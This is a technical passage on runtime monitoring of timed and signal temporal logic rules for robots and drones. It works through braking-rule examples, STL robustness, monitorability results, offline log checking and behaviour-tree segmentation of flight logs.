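This follows the timed Büchi automaton that Grosen and colleagues draw for "whenever *a* occurs, *b* follows within 30 time units". Its only accepting location is *free*.

| Time (s) | Event | *x* when the event arrives | Location afterwards |
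|---|---|---|---|
| 12.2 | *clear* | not yet in use | *free* |
| 12.3 | *hazard* | not yet in use | *counting*, with *x* reset to 0 |
| 12.4 | *hazard* | 0.1 | *counting* |
| 12.5 to 12.7 | *hazard* | 0.2 to 0.4 | *counting* |
| 12.8 | *hazard* | 0.5 | *counting* |
| 12.9 | *slow* | 0.6 | *late* |

While it is counting, the automaton doesn't reset *x* when another hazard occurs. The first unanswered hazard has the earliest deadline, and a *slow* event that meets this deadline also meets the deadlines of all the hazards since. One clock is therefore enough, however many hazards occur.

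This shortcut works only because the window starts at zero. If the rule instead requires the robot to depart between 2 and 5 s after every call, a departure at 10 s satisfies the rule for calls made between 5 s and 8 s, but not for a call made at 9 s. The monitor therefore has to store several call times at once, and if calls can come arbitrarily close together, no fixed amount of memory is enough. Amara and colleagues note that assuming a limit on the number of events per unit of time makes the memory bounded again. This assumption is safe for a real robot with a fixed logging rate.

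Grosen and colleagues turn automata into a monitor by adapting the LTL construction of Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart. They need one automaton for the formula and one for its negation, because timed Büchi automata can't in general be complemented. With MITL, an engineer can negate the formula and then translate the result. The rest works as it does for LTL, except that a state is now a location together with the clock values. The braking automaton can still accept some timed word from *free* with any value of *x*, and from *counting* with *x* ≤ 0.5. Once the automaton can only be in other states, the monitor reports "violated".

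Clock values are real numbers, so there can be infinitely many such states. The algorithm stores them as *zones*, sets described by constraints such as *x* ≤ 0.5 or *x* − *y* ≤ 2. Older methods divided the clock values into *regions*, whose number grows exponentially with the parameters of the automaton. According to Grosen and colleagues, using zones is often an order of magnitude faster.

The automaton for the negation of the braking rule branches on which hazard will remain unanswered. At 12.5 s it could be tracking the hazard from 12.3 s, the one from 12.4 s or the one from 12.5 s, or it could still be waiting for a later one. The monitor keeps all four possibilities.

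### Deadlines that pass in silence

Suppose the robot's logging program crashes just after 12.5 s, and the last event the monitor receives is a hazard. In the conference version of their work, Grosen and colleagues compute verdicts from the events alone. The events up to 12.5 s could still continue with (*slow*, 12.7), so the verdict is "inconclusive", and it stays that way even an hour later. The monitor would detect the missed deadline only when another event arrived.

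The extended version gives the monitor a second input, the current time *t*. An observation is a pair (ρ, *t*), and only continuations that start at *t* or later count as possible. For "*b* within 30 time units of *a*", with an *a* at time 20 and no *b* since, the verdict is "inconclusive" while *t* ≤ 50 and "violated" after that, even if no new event arrives. The robot's monitor can set a timer for the end of the window and raise the alarm when the timer expires.

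A rule can also be confirmed by time passing without new events. Suppose a robot has to make a delivery within the first 10 minutes and avoid collisions for the first 20. It starts its mission at minute 0, delivers at minute 3, sends a message at minute 7, and then nothing more happens. The verdict is "inconclusive" at minute 7 but "satisfied" at minute 22, because the first 20 minutes have passed without a collision. This example adapts one by Grosen and colleagues.

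A monitor that counts silence as evidence can report false violations when messages arrive late, because the pair (ρ, *t*) means that ρ contains every event up to time *t*. If a *slow* message is timestamped 12.7 s but the network delays it until 13 s, the monitor reports a violation that didn't happen and can't retract it. A monitor that reacts only to events would read the timestamp and accept the message. If the network is slow, the designer can postpone the timer by the longest expected delay, but this delays the alarm by the same amount.

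The definition also determines the verdict at exactly 12.8 s. The extended version lets several events share a timestamp, so a *slow* event could still follow the hazard at 12.8 s, and the violation is certain only once 12.8 s has passed. The conference version requires every timestamp to be larger than the last. A log with one line per time step meets that stricter condition, so the violation is certain as soon as the hazard line at 12.8 s is read.

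### "Nothing is observed after an hour"

The rule G_≥3600 false, with time in seconds, forbids any event an hour or more after the first one. MITL formulas describe infinite sequences of events. If time grows without bound along such a sequence, some events must come after the hour, so no such sequence satisfies the rule. An anticipating monitor therefore has to report "violated" at the start, even though switching the robot off within the hour would seem to satisfy the rule.

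A monitor that does not assume that time grows without bound also allows continuations in which infinitely many events occur before the hour ends. These satisfy the rule, so the monitor outputs "inconclusive" until the hour is up. Grosen and colleagues also give the opposite case, in which "some event occurs at least 20 time units after the first" is certain to hold from the beginning because the system has only one kind of event and time grows without bound. After events at times 0 and 10, a monitor without this assumption about time still allows further events at 19, 19.9, 19.99 and so on, so it gives no verdict until time 20.

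They exclude such continuations with a small additional automaton that accepts exactly the timed words in which time grows without bound. It has two locations, A and B, and a clock *z*. From A, any event leads to B and resets *z*. In B, the automaton stays as long as *z* < 1 and returns to A on the first event with *z* ≥ 1. It accepts if it visits A infinitely often, so at least one time unit must pass infinitely often. (Any other positive threshold would work equally well.)

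The monitor runs this automaton in parallel with the one for the property and considers only words that both accept. For "no event from time 20 on", the property's automaton has a clock that it never resets, and it allows events only while this clock is below 20. The additional automaton requires at least one time unit between two visits to A. After at most 20 such intervals, no further event is possible, so the two automata accept no common word. The emptiness check detects this before the monitor has read anything.

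The verdict "violated" is correct by the definitions, but it shows that the formula was a poor translation of the rule. If the robot may be switched off, the trace has to represent this, for instance with a regular "off" event. If the rule was meant to keep the robot from moving after an hour, the formula should be G_≥3600 ¬*moving*, which many executions satisfy.

### Timestamps known only to within an interval

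Real clocks have limited precision, and the clocks of different computers in one robot may show different times. Grosen and colleagues therefore give each event an interval [*l*, *u*] that contains its true time. A sequence of such events represents every timed word whose timestamps lie in the intervals. The verdict is "satisfied" only if every continuation of every such word satisfies the property, and "violated" only if no continuation of any of them does.

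One example property is "an *a* occurs 5 to 6 time units after the first event". Suppose the first event occurs at time 0 and the *a* at 5.4. If the timestamp places the *a* in [5, 6], the monitor can report "satisfied". If it only places the *a* in [5, 7], the monitor has to report "inconclusive", because the *a* may have occurred at 7. More precise timestamps can make an inconclusive verdict conclusive, but they never reverse a conclusive verdict.

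Suppose the first hazard occurred between 12.3 s and 12.4 s, and the robot became slow between 12.7 s and 12.9 s. Braking then took between 0.3 s and 0.6 s, so the monitor can't determine whether the robot met its deadline. Unlike most inconclusive verdicts, this one stays inconclusive, because later events give no more information about when the earlier ones occurred. With exact timestamps, a monitor can detect every violation of the braking rule, but uncertain timestamps can make it miss some permanently.

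If each timestamp can be wrong by up to ε in either direction, the measured gap between two events can differ from the true gap by up to 2ε. A monitor can confirm that the robot met the 0.5 s limit only if the measured gap is at most 0.5 − 2ε, and that it missed the limit only if the measured gap exceeds 0.5 + 2ε. With ε = 0.05 s, measured gaps between 0.4 s and 0.6 s are inconclusive. Because the measured gap can be 0.1 s longer than the true one, the robot must brake within 0.3 s for the monitor to confirm every time that it met the limit.

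The calculation is too pessimistic when one clock supplies both timestamps. If that clock is 0.05 s ahead, both readings are off by the same amount and the gap between them is exact. Intervals can't express this link between the errors. The method also assumes that the order of the events is known even when their exact times are not, which is reasonable for one computer's log but less so for a log merged from several.

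This extension requires little change to Grosen and colleagues' monitor. The monitor now advances its clocks to a range instead of a single value, and zones can already represent ranges. This may increase the number of zones to track.

### Which timed rules can a monitor decide?

A rule is weakly monitorable if at least one finite trace gets a conclusive verdict, and strongly monitorable if every finite trace can be extended to one that does. Grosen and colleagues show that whether software can check these conditions for a timed rule depends on the kind of automaton that represents it.

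For nondeterministic timed Büchi automata, both questions are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers them correctly for every such automaton. The proof builds on an older result that no algorithm can decide whether a nondeterministic timed automaton accepts every timed word. For strong monitorability, the proof takes an automaton that reads finite words and adds a new event, #. If the first # comes after a word that the automaton accepts, the new property holds whatever happens next. If it comes after a word that the automaton rejects, the property holds only if # occurs infinitely often, which no finite trace can confirm or rule out. The new property is therefore strongly monitorable exactly when the original automaton accepts every finite word. An algorithm for monitorability would also solve the older problem, which is impossible.

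The same obstacle affects monitoring. Before the first event, the verdict is "satisfied" if and only if the automaton accepts every infinite timed word. Therefore, no algorithm can compute verdicts from a nondeterministic automaton alone, so the monitor also needs the automaton for the negation.

For deterministic timed Muller automata, both forms of monitorability are decidable. "Deterministic" means that the automaton has one starting location and that any two transitions from the same location on the same letter have guards that can't both hold. A Muller automaton accepts a run if the set of locations it visits infinitely often is one of several listed sets. To obtain the negation, one lists the other sets instead and leaves the rest of the automaton unchanged. The algorithm can then proceed in three steps:

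1. Find the states in which the verdict is already conclusive, because no continuation satisfies the property or none violates it.
2. Search backwards for all states from which the automaton can reach one of these. The property is weakly monitorable if the starting state is among them.
3. Take the remaining states, from which no verdict can ever come, and search backwards from those. The property is strongly monitorable if the starting state can't reach any of them.

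The braking automaton is deterministic, and converting it to a Muller automaton changes only its acceptance condition. Its verdict is conclusive in *late*, and in *counting* once *x* > 0.5. From anywhere else, a hazard followed by more than half a second without a *slow* event leads to a conclusive verdict. Step 3 therefore finds no state from which a conclusive verdict is unreachable, so the rule is strongly monitorable.

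The August 2025 version of this proof contained a mistake, which Grosen and colleagues corrected that October, and the theorem still holds. The original test rejected a property if the automaton could reach a state that ruled out "satisfied" and a state that ruled out "violated", even if these were different states. The test should instead check whether the automaton can reach a single state that rules out both verdicts. Suppose a robot chooses a mode at the start: in patrol mode it must never collide, and in courier mode it must eventually deliver. In patrol mode, a monitor can never confirm the rule but can still refute it, and the reverse is true in courier mode. Some verdict always remains possible, so the rule is strongly monitorable, but the original test would have rejected it.

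Deterministic automata can't express everything that nondeterministic ones can, and translations from MITL generally produce nondeterministic ones. However, the negation of an MITL formula can also be translated into an automaton, and the undecidability proof doesn't assume that this second automaton is available. Grosen and colleagues leave open whether strong monitorability is decidable in that case. Their one positive result for nondeterministic automata is an algorithm that decides whether a "violated" verdict is possible within a given number of further events. For a rule that protects people, knowing this is often more useful than knowing whether the rule is strongly monitorable.

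#### Counting negations

Amara and colleagues instead give a test for MTL that examines only the form of the formula. Their requirement is also stricter, because a monitor must detect either every violation or every satisfaction. The test has three steps.

1. Rewrite the formula so that "until" is its only temporal operator. "Always" becomes a negated "until", since G φ is ¬(true U ¬φ).
2. Set aside every "until" whose window has an upper limit, and every one that merely encodes "next". Time or the next event will settle these.
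3. For each remaining "until", count the negations that enclose it.

A monitor can detect every violation if all the counts are odd, every satisfaction if all are even, and both if step 2 has set aside every "until".

The braking rule becomes ¬(true U (*hazard* ∧ ¬(true U_[0,0.5] *slow*))). The test ignores the inner "until" because it has a deadline. The outer one has no time limit and is under one negation, so a monitor can detect every violation. Without the deadline, the inner "until" would also count, and it is under two negations. The formula would then correctly fail the test, because one "until" is under an odd number of negations and the other is under an even number.

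The test is most useful for nested rules, where a deadline can obscure an open-ended duty. Consider "after every call, the robot departs within 5 s and eventually arrives", or G(*call* → F_[0,5] (*depart* ∧ F *arrive*)). The 5 s limit applies to the departure but not the arrival. A monitor can catch a robot that fails to depart in time, but not one that departs and never arrives. Amara and colleagues analyse a formula of the same shape and prove that no monitor can detect all its violations or all its satisfactions. The formula here is still strongly monitorable, because the robot could always fail to depart within 5 s of another call, which would let the monitor reach a verdict.

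A rule can fail the test and still be monitorable, and Amara and colleagues don't claim otherwise for MTL. For example, G(*p* ∨ F false) fails because it mixes an odd count with an even one, but it is equivalent to G *p*, and a monitor can detect every violation of it.

### From events to signals

To use MITL, someone first had to reduce the robot's speed to the letter *slow* or its absence. A speed of 0.29 m/s and a speed of 0.05 m/s became the same event. Signal Temporal Logic (STL), which Maler and Ničković introduced in *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals* (2004), builds its formulas directly on the measured quantities. The formulas have the syntax

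φ ::= *f*(*s*) > 0 | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | φ U_[*a*,*b*] φ,

where *s* is the signal, that is, the measured values as they change over time, and *f* is a function that turns the values at one instant into a number. For the robot, with distance *d* and speed *v*, "a person is within 2 m" is 2 − *d* > 0, and "the robot is slow" is 0.3 − *v* > 0. "Eventually" and "always" come from "until" as before. The braking rule reads

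G((2 − *d* > 0) → F_[0,0.5] (0.3 − *v* > 0)).

Because each basic condition compares a number with zero, its value also shows by how much the condition holds or fails. Fainekos and Pappas developed this idea in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals* (2009). They ask how far a signal can change before the verdict on it changes, and estimate this distance with rules that work through the formula piece by piece. Donzé and Maler give such rules for STL in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals* (2010). Write *r*(φ, *t*) for the robustness of φ at time *t*:

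- *r*(*f*(*s*) > 0, *t*) is the value of *f* at time *t*.
- *r*(¬φ, *t*) = −*r*(φ, *t*).
- *r*(φ ∧ ψ, *t*) is the smaller of *r*(φ, *t*) and *r*(ψ, *t*), and for φ ∨ ψ it is the larger.
- *r*(F_[*a*,*b*] φ, *t*) is the maximum of *r*(φ, *t*′) over all *t*′ from *t* + *a* to *t* + *b*.
- *r*(G_[*a*,*b*] φ, *t*) is the minimum over the same times.
- *r*(φ U_[*a*,*b*] ψ, *t*) is the maximum, over the same times *t*′, of the smaller of two numbers: *r*(ψ, *t*′), and the minimum of *r*(φ, *t*″) for *t*″ from *t* to *t*′.

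"And" takes the minimum of its parts' values because a conjunction is only as secure as its weaker part, and "always" takes the minimum over all the instants in its window. "Or" and "eventually" take the maximum because one true part, or one instant, is enough to satisfy them.

Suppose a person stands 1.5 m from the robot, and the robot logs these speeds:

| Time (s) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
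|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed *v* (m/s) | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| 0.3 − *v* | −0.6 | −0.4 | −0.25 | −0.12 | −0.04 | 0.02 |

At time 0, the robustness of "eventually slow within 0.5 s" is the maximum of the bottom row, 0.02. The condition "a person is within 2 m" has robustness 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. An implication φ → ψ is ¬φ ∨ ψ, so the rule inside the "always" has the larger of −0.5 and 0.02, which is 0.02. The robot obeys the rule at this step with 0.02 m/s to spare. If the last speed is 0.33 m/s instead, the bottom row ends in −0.03, and so does the calculation: the larger of −0.5 and −0.03 is −0.03. The robot violates the rule and misses the limit by 0.03 m/s. (For the step at 0.1 s the window would extend to 0.6 s, where the log has no entry yet.)

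A signal satisfies the formula if its robustness *r* is positive and violates it if *r* is negative. If *r* is exactly zero, the signal could do either. The verdict stays the same if measurement errors change the value of each basic condition by less than |*r*|. A speed sensor with an error of up to 0.05 m/s would therefore leave both results above in doubt, since 0.02 and 0.03 are smaller than the possible error.

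The guarantee can be overcautious because the rules evaluate each part of the formula separately. For example, "the robot is slow or it is not slow" is true at every speed, so no signal violates it and the distance to a violating signal is infinite. But at 0.28 m/s, the rules give it a robustness of only 0.02, the larger of 0.02 and −0.02.

### What robustness hides

Robustness compares quantities that have different units. Suppose a person stands 1.98 m away, and the robot never gets below 0.7 m/s in the next half second. In metres and metres per second, the robustness is the larger of −0.02 and −0.4, which is −0.02. This is a near miss in the sense that the rule wouldn't have applied if the person had stood 2 cm further away. If the engineer measures distance in centimetres, the two values become −2 and −0.4, so the robustness is −0.4. The sign is the same, but the size now comes from the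 speed instead of the distance. Dividing each condition by a typical value, say 2 m for the distance and 0.3 m/s for the speed, removes the dependence on units, but the choice of typical values then determines which violations look serious.

The minimum and maximum also keep only one extreme value. The robustness of a whole day's run is therefore −0.03 whether the robot violates its limit by 0.03 m/s once or fifty times.

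A second problem is that a log can miss violations between samples. For example, if a simpler rule requires the robot to always stay below 0.3 m/s and it logs 0.28 m/s at every step, the robustness of the log is 0.02. But if the samples are 0.1 s apart and the robot can speed up and slow down at 2 m/s², it can reach 0.38 m/s halfway between two samples and return to 0.28 m/s by the next one. Fainekos and Pappas address this by requiring the log to satisfy the rule with a margin. In this example, every instant is within 0.05 s of the nearest sample, so the speed can differ from that sample by at most 0.1 m/s. If the robustness of the log is greater than 0.1, the continuous signal satisfies the rule too. A robustness of 0.02 is too small to guarantee this.

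With "eventually", sampling can cause the opposite error. In the run that ends with 0.34 and 0.33 m/s, the speed could have dipped below 0.3 m/s between those two samples. The continuous signal would then satisfy the formula although the log violates it. A dip of a few hundredths of a second wouldn't improve safety, so this is again a weakness of the formula as much as of the sampling.

Finally, robustness measures how far a value is from its limit, not how late it reaches that limit. Suppose one robot stays at 0.31 m/s next to a person and never slows down, which gives a robustness of −0.01. Another brakes firmly but too late, so it is at 0.48 m/s when the half second ends and at 0.28 m/s a tenth of a second later. Its robustness is −0.18. The second robot ranks much worse by robustness, although it was only 0.1 s late and the first one never complied.

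Donzé and Maler therefore define a separate *time robustness*, which measures how far the moments at which the basic conditions become true or false can shift before the verdict changes. On this measure, the second robot misses by 0.1 s, while no shift would make the first satisfy the rule. Time robustness is also small for the run that satisfied the rule by 0.02 m/s, because that robot first became slow at the last sample in the window. If its whole braking manoeuvre had started 0.1 s later, its lowest speed by the deadline would have been 0.34 m/s, and it would have broken the rule.

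## Checking recorded logs after the run

After a run, a monitor can read the log in any order and as often as necessary. *Runtime Verification and Field-Based Testing for ROS-Based Robotic Systems* (Caldas, Piñera García and colleagues, 2024) calls this "post-mortem analysis". In *Specifying Monitors for Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, a thesis on monitoring drones, Schirmer (2025) offers the "hot take" that offline monitoring currently has more impact on autonomous systems than online monitoring. Because the drone doesn't need the result during flight, the analysis can take minutes and run on a large computer on the ground.

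### One pass, from the end to the beginning

The braking rule in STL is G((2 − *d* > 0) → F_[0,0.5] (0.3 − *v* > 0)), where *d* is the distance to the nearest person and *v* is the robot's speed. To evaluate it, the monitor must find the largest value of 0.3 − *v* in the half second after each log line. Neighbouring half-second windows overlap almost completely, so searching each one from scratch would read the same lines many times.

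Donzé, Ferrère and Maler published an algorithm in 2013 that avoids this. As *Time Robustness in MTL and Expressivity in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (2015) describes it, the algorithm slides a window over the log once, from right to left. On a log with regular samples, the monitor keeps a short list of candidates, which are the lines that could still supply the maximum for this window or an earlier one. At each line it does three things:

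1. It deletes candidates that lie more than 0.5 s after the current line.
2. It deletes candidates whose value is no larger than the current one. The current line is at least as good, and it will stay in the window longer as the window moves left.
3. It adds the current line.

The latest remaining candidate then always has the largest value in the window. On the braking trace from the beginning of the report, the pass starts at 12.9 s and runs as follows:

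| Time (s) | 0.3 − *v* | Candidates (times) | Largest value in window | *d* − 2 | Value of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.9 | 0.1 | 12.9 | 0.1 | −0.6 | 0.1 |
| 12.8 | −0.1 | 12.8, 12.9 | 0.1 | −0.5 | 0.1 |
| 12.7 | −0.3 | 12.7, 12.8, 12.9 | 0.1 | −0.5 | 0.1 |
| 12.6 | −0.5 | 12.6, 12.7, 12.8, 12.9 | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0.1 |
| 12.5 | −0.5 | 12.5, 12.7, 12.8, 12.9 | 0.1 | −0.3 | 0.1 |
| 12.4 | −0.5 | 12.4, 12.7, 12.8, 12.9 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.1 |
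| 12.3 | −0.5 | 12.3, 12.7, 12.8 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| 12.2 | −0.5 | 12.2, 12.7 | −0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Each value in the last column is the larger of the two before it, and the column's minimum, −0.1, is the robustness of the whole rule. It comes from the line at 12.3 s, so an engineer also learns which encounter to look at.

Each line enters the list once and leaves it at most once, so the work grows in proportion to the length of the log, however long the window is. An hour of data at 100 readings a second has 360,000 lines. With a one-minute window, searching every window separately takes over two billion comparisons, while using the list takes about a million. If one "always" or "eventually" contains another, the outer one needs its own pass over the results of the inner one.

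### What an online monitor has to wait for

At 12.3 s, an online monitor without prediction doesn't yet have the next half second of data. RTAMT, the tool by Yamaguchi and colleagues, handles this by rewriting rules about the future as rules about the past. The part of the braking rule inside the "always" becomes "if a person was within 2 m exactly 0.5 s ago, the robot has been slow at some time since then". The monitor evaluates this at every step and reports the violation at 12.8 s. Even if the robot slows after 0.1 s and so satisfies the rule, the monitor waits the full half second before publishing the value for that encounter.

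The lengths of nested windows add up. For "during the next 10 s, every request gets a grant within 5 s", the monitor has to wait 15 s before it has all the data for a given starting time. The rewriting only works for rules whose windows are all bounded, because a window without an upper limit would mean waiting forever. A violation can show up before the full wait is over, since one unanswered request is enough to break the rule, and the rewritten rule fails 5 s after that request.

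An online monitor can also publish a range instead of waiting for one number, as in *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (2015). At 12.5 s, the best value of 0.3 − *v* since 12.3 s is −0.5, and the most it can still reach is 0.3, when the robot stands still. The person's distance of 1.9 m at 12.3 s contributes −0.1, so the rule's value for that line lies between −0.1 and 0.3. The range includes both negative and positive values, so it doesn't settle the verdict, but it narrows as samples arrive. A simple implementation would store the signal over the whole time horizon and repeat the offline calculation at every sample. The paper's algorithm avoids this repetition with the same kind of candidate list, and *mstlo* (2026), a monitoring library in the programming language Rust, builds on it too.

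RTAMT has an offline monitor, which takes a complete log in one call, and an online monitor, which takes new samples as they arrive and returns an updated robustness value each time. Each has a version for regularly spaced samples and a version for samples that can arrive at any time. Yamaguchi and colleagues measured about 0.5 ms per sample for the slowest combination, the irregular version written in Python. At that rate, an hour of robot data at ten samples a second takes 18 s to check. In their online tests of a rule whose window ranged from 100 to a million time units, C++ was roughly ten times faster than Python. They ran these tests on a ten-core desktop with 128 GB of memory. A small computer on a robot would be slower, and an average time doesn't guarantee that every update finishes on time.

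### When the log stops too soon

Suppose the braking log ends at 12.5 s, when the robot is still fast but has 0.3 s left to slow down. An analyst can call the requirement violated because the robot doesn't slow down before the log ends, or satisfied because the deadline hasn't passed. They can also call it inconclusive, as an LTL₃ monitor would.

The choice can account for most of the violations counted. In a hypothetical eight-hour day, a robot starts a new log file every minute and produces 480 files. Three files contain a missed deadline. In 12 others, a person comes near during the last half second and the robot is still moving fast when the file ends. For 11 of those 12, the next file shows that the robot slowed in time.

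| Treatment of open deadlines | Violations reported |
|---|---|
| Violated | 15 |
| Satisfied | 3 |
| Inconclusive | 3, plus 12 open cases |
| Files joined before checking | 4 |

Joining the files gives the right answer, except for deadlines still open when the last file of the day ends. A log may also end because the robot lost power or hit something, in which case an open deadline may be its most important entry. For accident analysis, it is therefore safer to count open cases separately than to report them as satisfied or violated.

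Tools often make this choice in their definitions, where a user may not notice it. In the definition that Yamaguchi and colleagues use, a window that extends past the end of the log shrinks to the part inside it. "Eventually" then fails if nothing has happened by the last sample, and "always" holds if nothing has gone wrong by then. Schirmer also counts an unfinished "eventually" as a violation, but he treats a bounded "always" differently. In his definition, a basic condition is false at any position past the end. If a drone has to hold its position for 1,000 log entries and the log stops after 600 good ones, the verdict is "violated" under his definition and "satisfied" under RTAMT's. (Read literally, Schirmer's clause would also make an "always" without a time limit fail on every finite log. His explanation makes clear that such a rule only has to hold until the log ends.)

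### Splitting a flight log into phases

Many robot tasks consist of phases with different rules. To land on a ship, for example, a drone flies to a position near the ship, holds it for about five seconds, moves above the touchdown point and descends. A verdict of "violated" on the whole flight doesn't show which phase went wrong, and the log has no markers between phases.

Schirmer describes such tasks with *temporal behaviour trees*. Ordinary behaviour trees are widely used to program robots. Their leaves are actions, and their inner nodes combine these actions, for example by running them in sequence or by switching to another plan when one fails. A temporal behaviour tree keeps this structure but has a rule at each leaf, usually in STL, describing what the log should look like if the action succeeded. Engineers who already have a behaviour tree can reuse its structure for the specification.

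A sequence node requires the log to split into consecutive parts that satisfy the node's subtrees in order. For a sequence of two subtrees *T*₁ and *T*₂ and a log with *N* entries, the robustness is

max over all split points *u* of min( *r*(*T*₁, entries up to *u*), *r*(*T*₂, entries after *u*) ).

For every possible split, the monitor takes the value of the worse part, then picks the split where that value is highest. Suppose three splits between "reach the position" and "hold the position" give the pairs (0.8, −0.2), (0.5, 0.3) and (−0.1, 0.6). The worse values are −0.2, 0.3 and −0.1, so the monitor picks the second split and reports 0.3. The chosen splits for the whole tree form a *segmentation*, which assigns each phase to a stretch of the log. This segmentation gives the flight its highest possible value, so if a phase still fails, no other division of the log would have made the whole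 flight pass.

How the monitor treats open deadlines now matters inside the log as well, since each part has its own end. The monitor can enforce "Hold the position for 1,000 entries" only because it counts entries beyond the end of the part as failures. If it shortened the window to fit the part, it could assign a single good entry to this phase and pass it.

Time limits on phases need similar care, as Schirmer found with his own earlier definition, which checked only whether a phase succeeded within the first *t* entries of its part of the log. Suppose the property is "*a* within 10 entries, then *b* within 10 entries", and a log of 30 entries has *a* at entry 9 and *b* at entry 25. The log should fail, since *b* must come by entry 20. But if the log was split after entry 20, *a* and *b* each fell within the first 10 entries of their own part, so both phases passed. The thesis now requires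 the whole part to be no longer than the limit, which rules out this split.

#### The algorithm and its shortcuts

Schirmer finds the best segmentation with dynamic programming, which solves each subproblem once and stores the answer in a table. The table has a cell for each subtree and each pair of start and end positions. Filling in a cell for a sequence can require trying every split between the two positions, so the total work is at most proportional to *N*³ times the size of the tree. A log of 25,000 entries has over 300 million pairs of start and end positions, which makes the exact method too slow.

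The first shortcut keeps one entry from each block of *δ* entries. It applies if no basic condition changes between true and false within a block and the rules' time limits are multiples of *δ*. If the thinned log satisfies the tree, so does the full log, but if the thinned log fails, the full log may still satisfy it. For example, suppose the rule is "*p* occurs, and then *p* occurs again", and *p* holds only at entries 3 and 4 of a six-entry log. The full log passes because it can be split between those two entries. With *δ* = 2, only one of them remains, so the thinned log fails.

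The second shortcut, *lazy evaluation*, stops at the first split that is good enough instead of looking for the best. It always gets the sign of the robustness right but may get its size wrong.

Schirmer tested both on eight logs of landings on a ship, which came from a simulation and not from real flights. Each covers about two minutes and has between 22,046 and 25,313 entries. The tree allows four approaches, which differ in the drone's starting position and heading. With thinning alone, the results were:

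| Intended approach | Wind from | Entries kept | Time | Approach found | Worst phase and its robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45-degree | front | 1 in 50 | 4 s | 45-degree | descent, 0.49 |
| 45-degree | side | 1 in 200 | under 1 s | 45-degree | descent, 0.45 |
| Lateral | front | 1 in 100 | under 1 s | lateral | descent, 0.39 |
| Lateral | side | 1 in 100 | under 1 s | lateral | descent, 0.30 |
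| Oblique | front | 1 in 25 | 29 s | 45-degree | move to position, −0.58 |
| Oblique | side | 1 in 25 | 28 s | 45-degree | move to position, −0.34 |
| Straight-in | front | 1 in 200 | under 1 s | straight-in | descent, −0.60 |
| Straight-in | side | 1 in 200 | under 1 s | straight-in | descent, 0.22 |

(The thesis prints the shortest times as "<0" seconds, which presumably means less than one.)

Five of the eight landings pass in the thinned logs, which means they also pass in the full logs. The other three may have failed, but this isn't certain. The descent is the weakest phase in six of the eight logs. The descent's robustness can't exceed 1, because the rule allows the drone to be up to a metre off target.

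The two oblique landings are the most informative. In an oblique approach the drone should fly at an angle to the ship's heading, but the monitor matched both logs to the 45-degree approach, in which the drone and ship have the same heading. Schirmer then had the algorithm find the best segmentation that used the oblique approach, and that segmentation scored worse. He concluded that the controller hadn't turned the drone far enough, which an overall verdict of "violated" would not have indicated.

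Lazy evaluation didn't speed up the oblique cases, because they had no acceptable split at which it could stop early. Where it did stop early, the robustness margins became much less useful. For the 45-degree landing with wind from the front, the reported robustness fell from 0.49 to 0.05. Thinning alone is therefore better for ranking landings by how close they came to failing.

Segmentation also works on logs of human behaviour. Schirmer applied it to a study in which 13 people each flew a simulated drone past six waypoints 25 times. Most people completed the first leg, but very few ever completed the second. He suspects that an obstacle right beside that leg's waypoint made it difficult.

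The thesis also covers *trace repair*, which finds the smallest change to a failed log that would make it pass. The result shows an engineer what the drone should have done differently. The method needs a linear model of the drone's motion, and the repaired flight must be consistent with that model. Solving the whole problem at once took over 2,000 s for a log of 1,014 entries. Repairing only the failed segments, and widening the repair when that wasn't enough, took under 30 s.

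### What the log leaves out

All these calculations assume that the log is complete, but real logs have gaps, and programs often fill them by repeating the last known value. If the robot's distance sensor drops out for two seconds just before a person steps in front of it, the filled log shows an empty floor, and the monitor finds no violation even if the robot broke its rule. The log should mark missing values so that the monitor can return "inconclusive" for that period.

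Mismatched clocks cause errors that are harder to see. Schirmer notes that a monitor running on the drone's own computer can use the drone's clock, while synchronising a separate device takes extra work. In the braking example, suppose the camera's clock runs 0.2 s ahead of the motor controller's. The log then records the person's arrival at 12.5 s instead of 12.3 s. When the robot slows at 12.9 s, the monitor calculates a delay of 0.4 s and passes the run, although the robot really took 0.6 s. With the full log, an engineer can often estimate the offset by finding an event that both devices recorded, such as a hard stop.

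Sensors can also record things that never happened. A GPS receiver with few satellites in view may report a sudden jump in position, which may make a drone seem to have left its permitted area. Schirmer suggests that monitors tolerate short glitches that pose no danger. He also gives a rule that warns when the average number of satellites over one second falls below seven. On a recorded log, a rule like this shows which position data deserve less trust.

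Perception errors are more serious, because the log records what the robot believed. An experiment by Yamaguchi and colleagues shows how much depends on knowing the truth. They simulated a Toyota service robot and monitored four rules:

- The whole system: the robot's true distance from every obstacle stays above a limit.
- Perception: the error in the estimated positions may exceed a limit for a while, but not for long.
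- Planner: the planned path keeps its distance from the obstacles as the robot perceives them.
- Controller: the robot follows the planned path closely.

They then made the planner produce wrong waypoints, and the robot drove into a desk. The planner violated its rule before the whole system violated its own, while perception still satisfied its rule, so the planner was the likely cause. They caution that one component's failure doesn't always cause the whole system to fail.

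Checking the first two rules requires the true positions, which the simulator supplied. A real robot's log usually contains only the perceived positions. If the robot had failed to detect the desk, its path would still have avoided every obstacle it had detected, so the planner's rule would have held until the collision. A second, independent sensor helps reveal such errors. In a flight test, Schirmer and his collaborators compared a drone's machine-learning object detector with a simpler detector based on lidar, which measures distance with laser light. If two such detectors disagree in a log, at least one was wrong, even if nobody knows the true positions.

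### Violations between two samples

A log with few samples leaves long gaps, and the verdict can depend on how the monitor fills them. Suppose a robot must slow down by 12.8 s, and its log shows 0.36 m/s at 12.7 s and 0.2 m/s at 12.9 s. A straight line between the samples gives 0.28 m/s at the deadline, so the robot has slowed enough in time. If the monitor instead holds each value until the next sample, the speed at the deadline is 0.36 m/s and the robot is late. RTAMT's version for irregular samples holds values, while the algorithm of Donzé, Ferrère and Maler draws straight lines.

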